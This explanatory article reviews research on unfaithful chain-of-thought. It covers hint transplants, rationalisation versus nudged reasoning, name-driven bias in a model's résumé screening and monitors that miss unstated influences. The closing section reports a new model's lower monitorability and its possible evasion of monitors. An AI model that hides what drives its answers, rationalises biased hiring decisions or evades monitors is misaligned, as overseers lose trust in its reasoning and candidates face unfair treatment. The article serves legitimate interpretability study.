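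The share of hinted answers rose over the trace, usually without a large jump at any one sentence. The model without the hint didn't immediately reject the biased reasoning. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider.

### A rise that selection guarantees

Every trace in this experiment ended in the hinted answer. By its last sentence, a trace has usually stated its answer or come close, so the transplanted text will lead most rollouts to that answer even if no hint influenced the trace. The final height of the curve is therefore weak evidence of the hint's influence.

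An independent blog post, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, tested this with two smaller models. It first transplanted the 14-billion-parameter model's traces from prompts with a hint, then its correct traces from prompts without one.

| Model that continued the trace | Transplanted traces | Answer counted | Share with no transplant | Share after the full trace |
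|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Hinted | Hinted answer | 30% | 93% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Correct | Right answer | 33% | 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hinted | Hinted answer | 30% | 77% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct | Right answer | 36% | 84% |

The smaller models followed the correct traces about as readily as the hinted ones. Qwen3-1.7B resisted some traces, but this depended on which answer it already favoured. On seven questions it followed the correct trace and mostly resisted the hinted one, and it had almost never chosen the hinted answer to those questions by itself. On six others it did the reverse, and it had rarely chosen the right answer to those by itself. The groups are small, but they give no sign that the model was detecting bias.

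The post also reports that the 47 entries in the original data cover only 38 different questions, so the 40 problems may include duplicates.

A closer control would use the original model's own traces from prompts without a hint that end in the same wrong answer. On the 28 questions that the post shares with the original results, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the hinted answer about 30% of the time without any hint, so 100 runs of a typical question would yield around 30 such traces. If their curves looked like those of the hinted traces, the hint would be making the model write a kind of trace it already writes without the hint more often, without changing how the reasoning unfolds.

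Another option is to transplant randomly chosen traces, regardless of their final answer. The average curve for traces written without a hint should then be flat, because sentences that make an answer more likely balance those that make it less likely. Any average rise for the hinted traces would be due to the hint.

### When the influence appears

Linzmayer and Elhadad used transplants to compare two kinds of misleading sentence. One presented false clinical evidence for a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the option was correct. They took 20 silent traces of each kind from the same 14-billion-parameter model, cut them after every fourth sentence and drew 30 rollouts from each cut.

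With false evidence, the median trace reached a 50% chance of the wrong answer 35% of the way through, compared with 72% for a bare assertion. False evidence seems to enter the reasoning early, for instance by changing how the model interprets the symptoms, whereas an assertion gives the model no such material to reason from.

The researchers had no control traces from prompts without a misleading sentence, and they acknowledge that the late rise may just reflect when the model normally settles on an answer. This weakens conclusions from a single curve more than the comparison between the two sets of traces, since they selected both sets the same way. But all 40 traces came from one model, and silent traces were uncommon in this study, so the timing may differ in traces that mention the misleading sentence.

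### Nudged reasoning or rationalisation

Macar and colleagues describe their silent traces as "nudged reasoning", meaning that the model reasons its way to the answer, but the hint biases many small choices along the way, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack. The competing view is that the model adopts the hinted answer first and then writes a justification for it. The researchers accept that their results partly fit this view, since the hint leads the model to write reasons that favour the hinted answer.

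The researchers prefer the first view partly because earlier work found that in more than 80% of cases, hints did not change the answer. If the model adopted whatever answer it saw, hints would change its answer much more often. But this is weak evidence about the 40 questions in the transplant experiment, which they chose because the hint did change the answer.

The gradual rise doesn't settle the matter either, because a model that has already chosen its answer can still build a case for it gradually. In a transplant, the rollouts come from the model without the hint, so they show how persuasive the text is, not whether the model that wrote it had already chosen an answer. Fewer uses of "Wait" also fit both views, since a model that has already chosen its answer has less to reconsider.

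To tell the two views apart, a researcher has to keep the hint in the prompt and remove the reasoning. If the model still gives the hinted answer, it didn't need the trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* did this by replacing silent traces with three dots. In two larger models, the result depended on the kind of hint. When the prompt's metadata gave the answer, nearly all answers stayed the same in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. When the hint was a black square that marked the right options in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question, removing the trace changed up to 72% of answers. So both views may be right, with rationalisation more common when the hint openly gives the answer and nudging more common when the model has to infer it.

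### Traces with no decisive step

Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, in its long-reasoning mode, 100 anecdotes in which people asked an online forum whether they had behaved badly. The forum had overwhelmingly judged that they had. A second version of each prompt added the cue that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. The researchers sampled one trace for each version and measured every step's self-advantage, the change in the probability of the trace's own answer.

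The cue reduced the share of traces with at least one consequential step, meaning one that changed this probability by more than 0.1, from 58% to 15%. It also raised the share of answers that agreed with the expert from 37% to 95%. The drop in consequential steps appeared both on the questions where the model changed its answer and on the 37 where it had agreed with the expert without the cue.

This result is compatible with that of Macar and colleagues, who found that the sentences of a hinted trace steadily push the model towards the hinted answer, because the two studies drew their rollouts from different prompts. Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt, so the model was often almost certain to agree with the expert before it wrote anything, and no step could raise the probability much further. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so the model started from its usual rate of giving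 the hinted answer, which the steps could still raise.

The invented figures below show how one trace about the coat could give both results. The hint is again the friend saying 80 euros.

| Trace cut after | Rollouts ending in 80, hint kept | Rollouts ending in 80, hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| (no reasoning) | 95% | 30% |
| "The price goes up by 25% and then down by 25%." | 96% | 38% |
| "So both changes are 25%." | 96% | 47% |
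| "One is a rise and the other is a cut." | 97% | 55% |
| "They pull in opposite directions." | 97% | 64% |

With the hint removed, the four sentences together raise the share by 34 percentage points, but no single sentence raises it by more than 9. At a threshold of 0.1, therefore, no step in either column would count as consequential.

Small shifts are probably the less important explanation. A rise from 30% to 99% over 16 sentences, about the average length of the traces with a cue, is only about 4 points per sentence. But the procedure of Du and colleagues often mistakes a gradual rise for a sudden one, and did so in 67% of simulated series where the change was spread evenly over ten steps. If the rise had been gradual in most of their traces with a cue, many more than 15% would probably have contained a step labelled as consequential.

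Macar and colleagues used only traces that never mention the hint, while the traces in Du and colleagues' study could mention the expert, and at least one did. With either kind of trace, the model may need its reasoning even if no single step has much effect.

### Bias in résumé screening

A candidate's name on a résumé is a realistic influence, unlike an artificial hint. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé appeared under four different names, stereotypically those of a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man. Ethnicity and gender almost never appear as reasons in the traces.

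The researchers selected eight prompts on which the model's decisions varied, with an average of 46% in favour of an interview. They sampled 500 traces for each résumé and name, then drew a single rollout from every sentence. They replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and grouped each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters by the similarity of their embeddings. The effect of a cluster C is

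effect(C) = the average, over all sentences in C, of [P(yes after the sentence) − P(yes before it)]

With one rollout per sentence, only the average over many sentences is informative. Suppose a cluster contains 400 sentences calling the candidate overqualified. If 220 of the 400 rollouts started before these sentences end in an interview, and 180 of the 400 started after them do, the effect is −10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5.

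Remarks that the candidate was overqualified were among the most common sentences that strongly lowered the chance of an interview. Mentioning skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often lowered it too.

The researchers then compared the two groups with the largest difference in interview rates, Black women and White men. For each cluster, they calculated how much more often its sentences appeared for Black women than for White men. This difference had a correlation of 0.25 with the cluster's effect (p = 0.004), so sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often for Black women. The name seems to change which reasons the model writes down, and those reasons affect the decision.

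The correlation of 0.25 is weak, since frequency differences account for only about 6% of the variation in effects. The number of clusters is also unclear. Eight résumés with 32 clusters each would give 256 points, and the p-value would be far below the published 0.004. The published value fits 128 points, or 16 clusters per résumé, which is also the number the researchers use in their next analysis.

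### What a mediation share can establish

To estimate how much of the gap between candidates the sentences explain, the researchers fitted a regression for each résumé. In its usual form, the regression is

decision = a + c′ × name + the sum, over 16 clusters, of βᵢ × presentᵢ + error

The decision is 1 for an interview and 0 otherwise, the name is 1 for one candidate and 0 for the other, and presentᵢ is 1 if a sentence from cluster i appears in the trace. If c is the gap between the candidates without the sentences in the regression, then the mediated share is

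share = (c − c′) ÷ c

Across the eight résumés, the sentences mediated an average of 77.5% of the gap in interview rates between candidates. At that share, a gap of 10 percentage points would shrink to 2.25 points once the regression included the sentences. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight.

The researchers assigned the names, so the name's effects on the decision and on which sentences appear are causal. They didn't assign the sentences, and a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" can predict the decision without affecting it. If such a sentence predicted the decision perfectly, c′ would be zero and the mediated share would be 100%, even if the name had determined the decision before the model started writing. A high share is therefore consistent with both rationalisation and nudged reasoning.

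The share is also unstable when the gap is small. With 500 traces per name and decisions near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 3 percentage points, so if the measured gap is 5 points, the true gap could easily be 1 or 10. Dividing by a gap this uncertain can give shares below zero or above 100%, and a few extreme values can shift the average of the eight shares. Reporting each résumé's gap next to its share would help readers judge how far to trust the 77.5%.

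Macar and colleagues acknowledge that the regression doesn't use resampling and intend it only as an estimate of how much the sentences could explain. Still, the regression shows that a bias can be visible across many traces even when no single trace mentions it. An auditor of a hiring system could compare how often each reason appears for otherwise identical candidates with different names. To test whether those reasons cause the gap in decisions, the auditor could transplant traces written for one name into the prompt with the other name, after changing any names and pronouns, and measure how closely the decisions follow the traces.

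### Monitoring for unstated influences

A monitor usually has only one trace to read, and influences that the trace doesn't mention are harder to detect. Linzmayer and Elhadad had GPT-4.1-mini look for medical answers that a misleading sentence had changed. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 78% of them when reading gpt-oss-120b's traces, but at most 32% when reading any model's visible responses. The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers based the monitor's instructions on the same data. In every setting they tried, the changed answers were harder to detect when the text didn't mention the misleading sentence.

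Traces from the newest models may be less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" from its earlier models to GPT-6 Astra in how well monitors can use the chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also said that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though its evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them.
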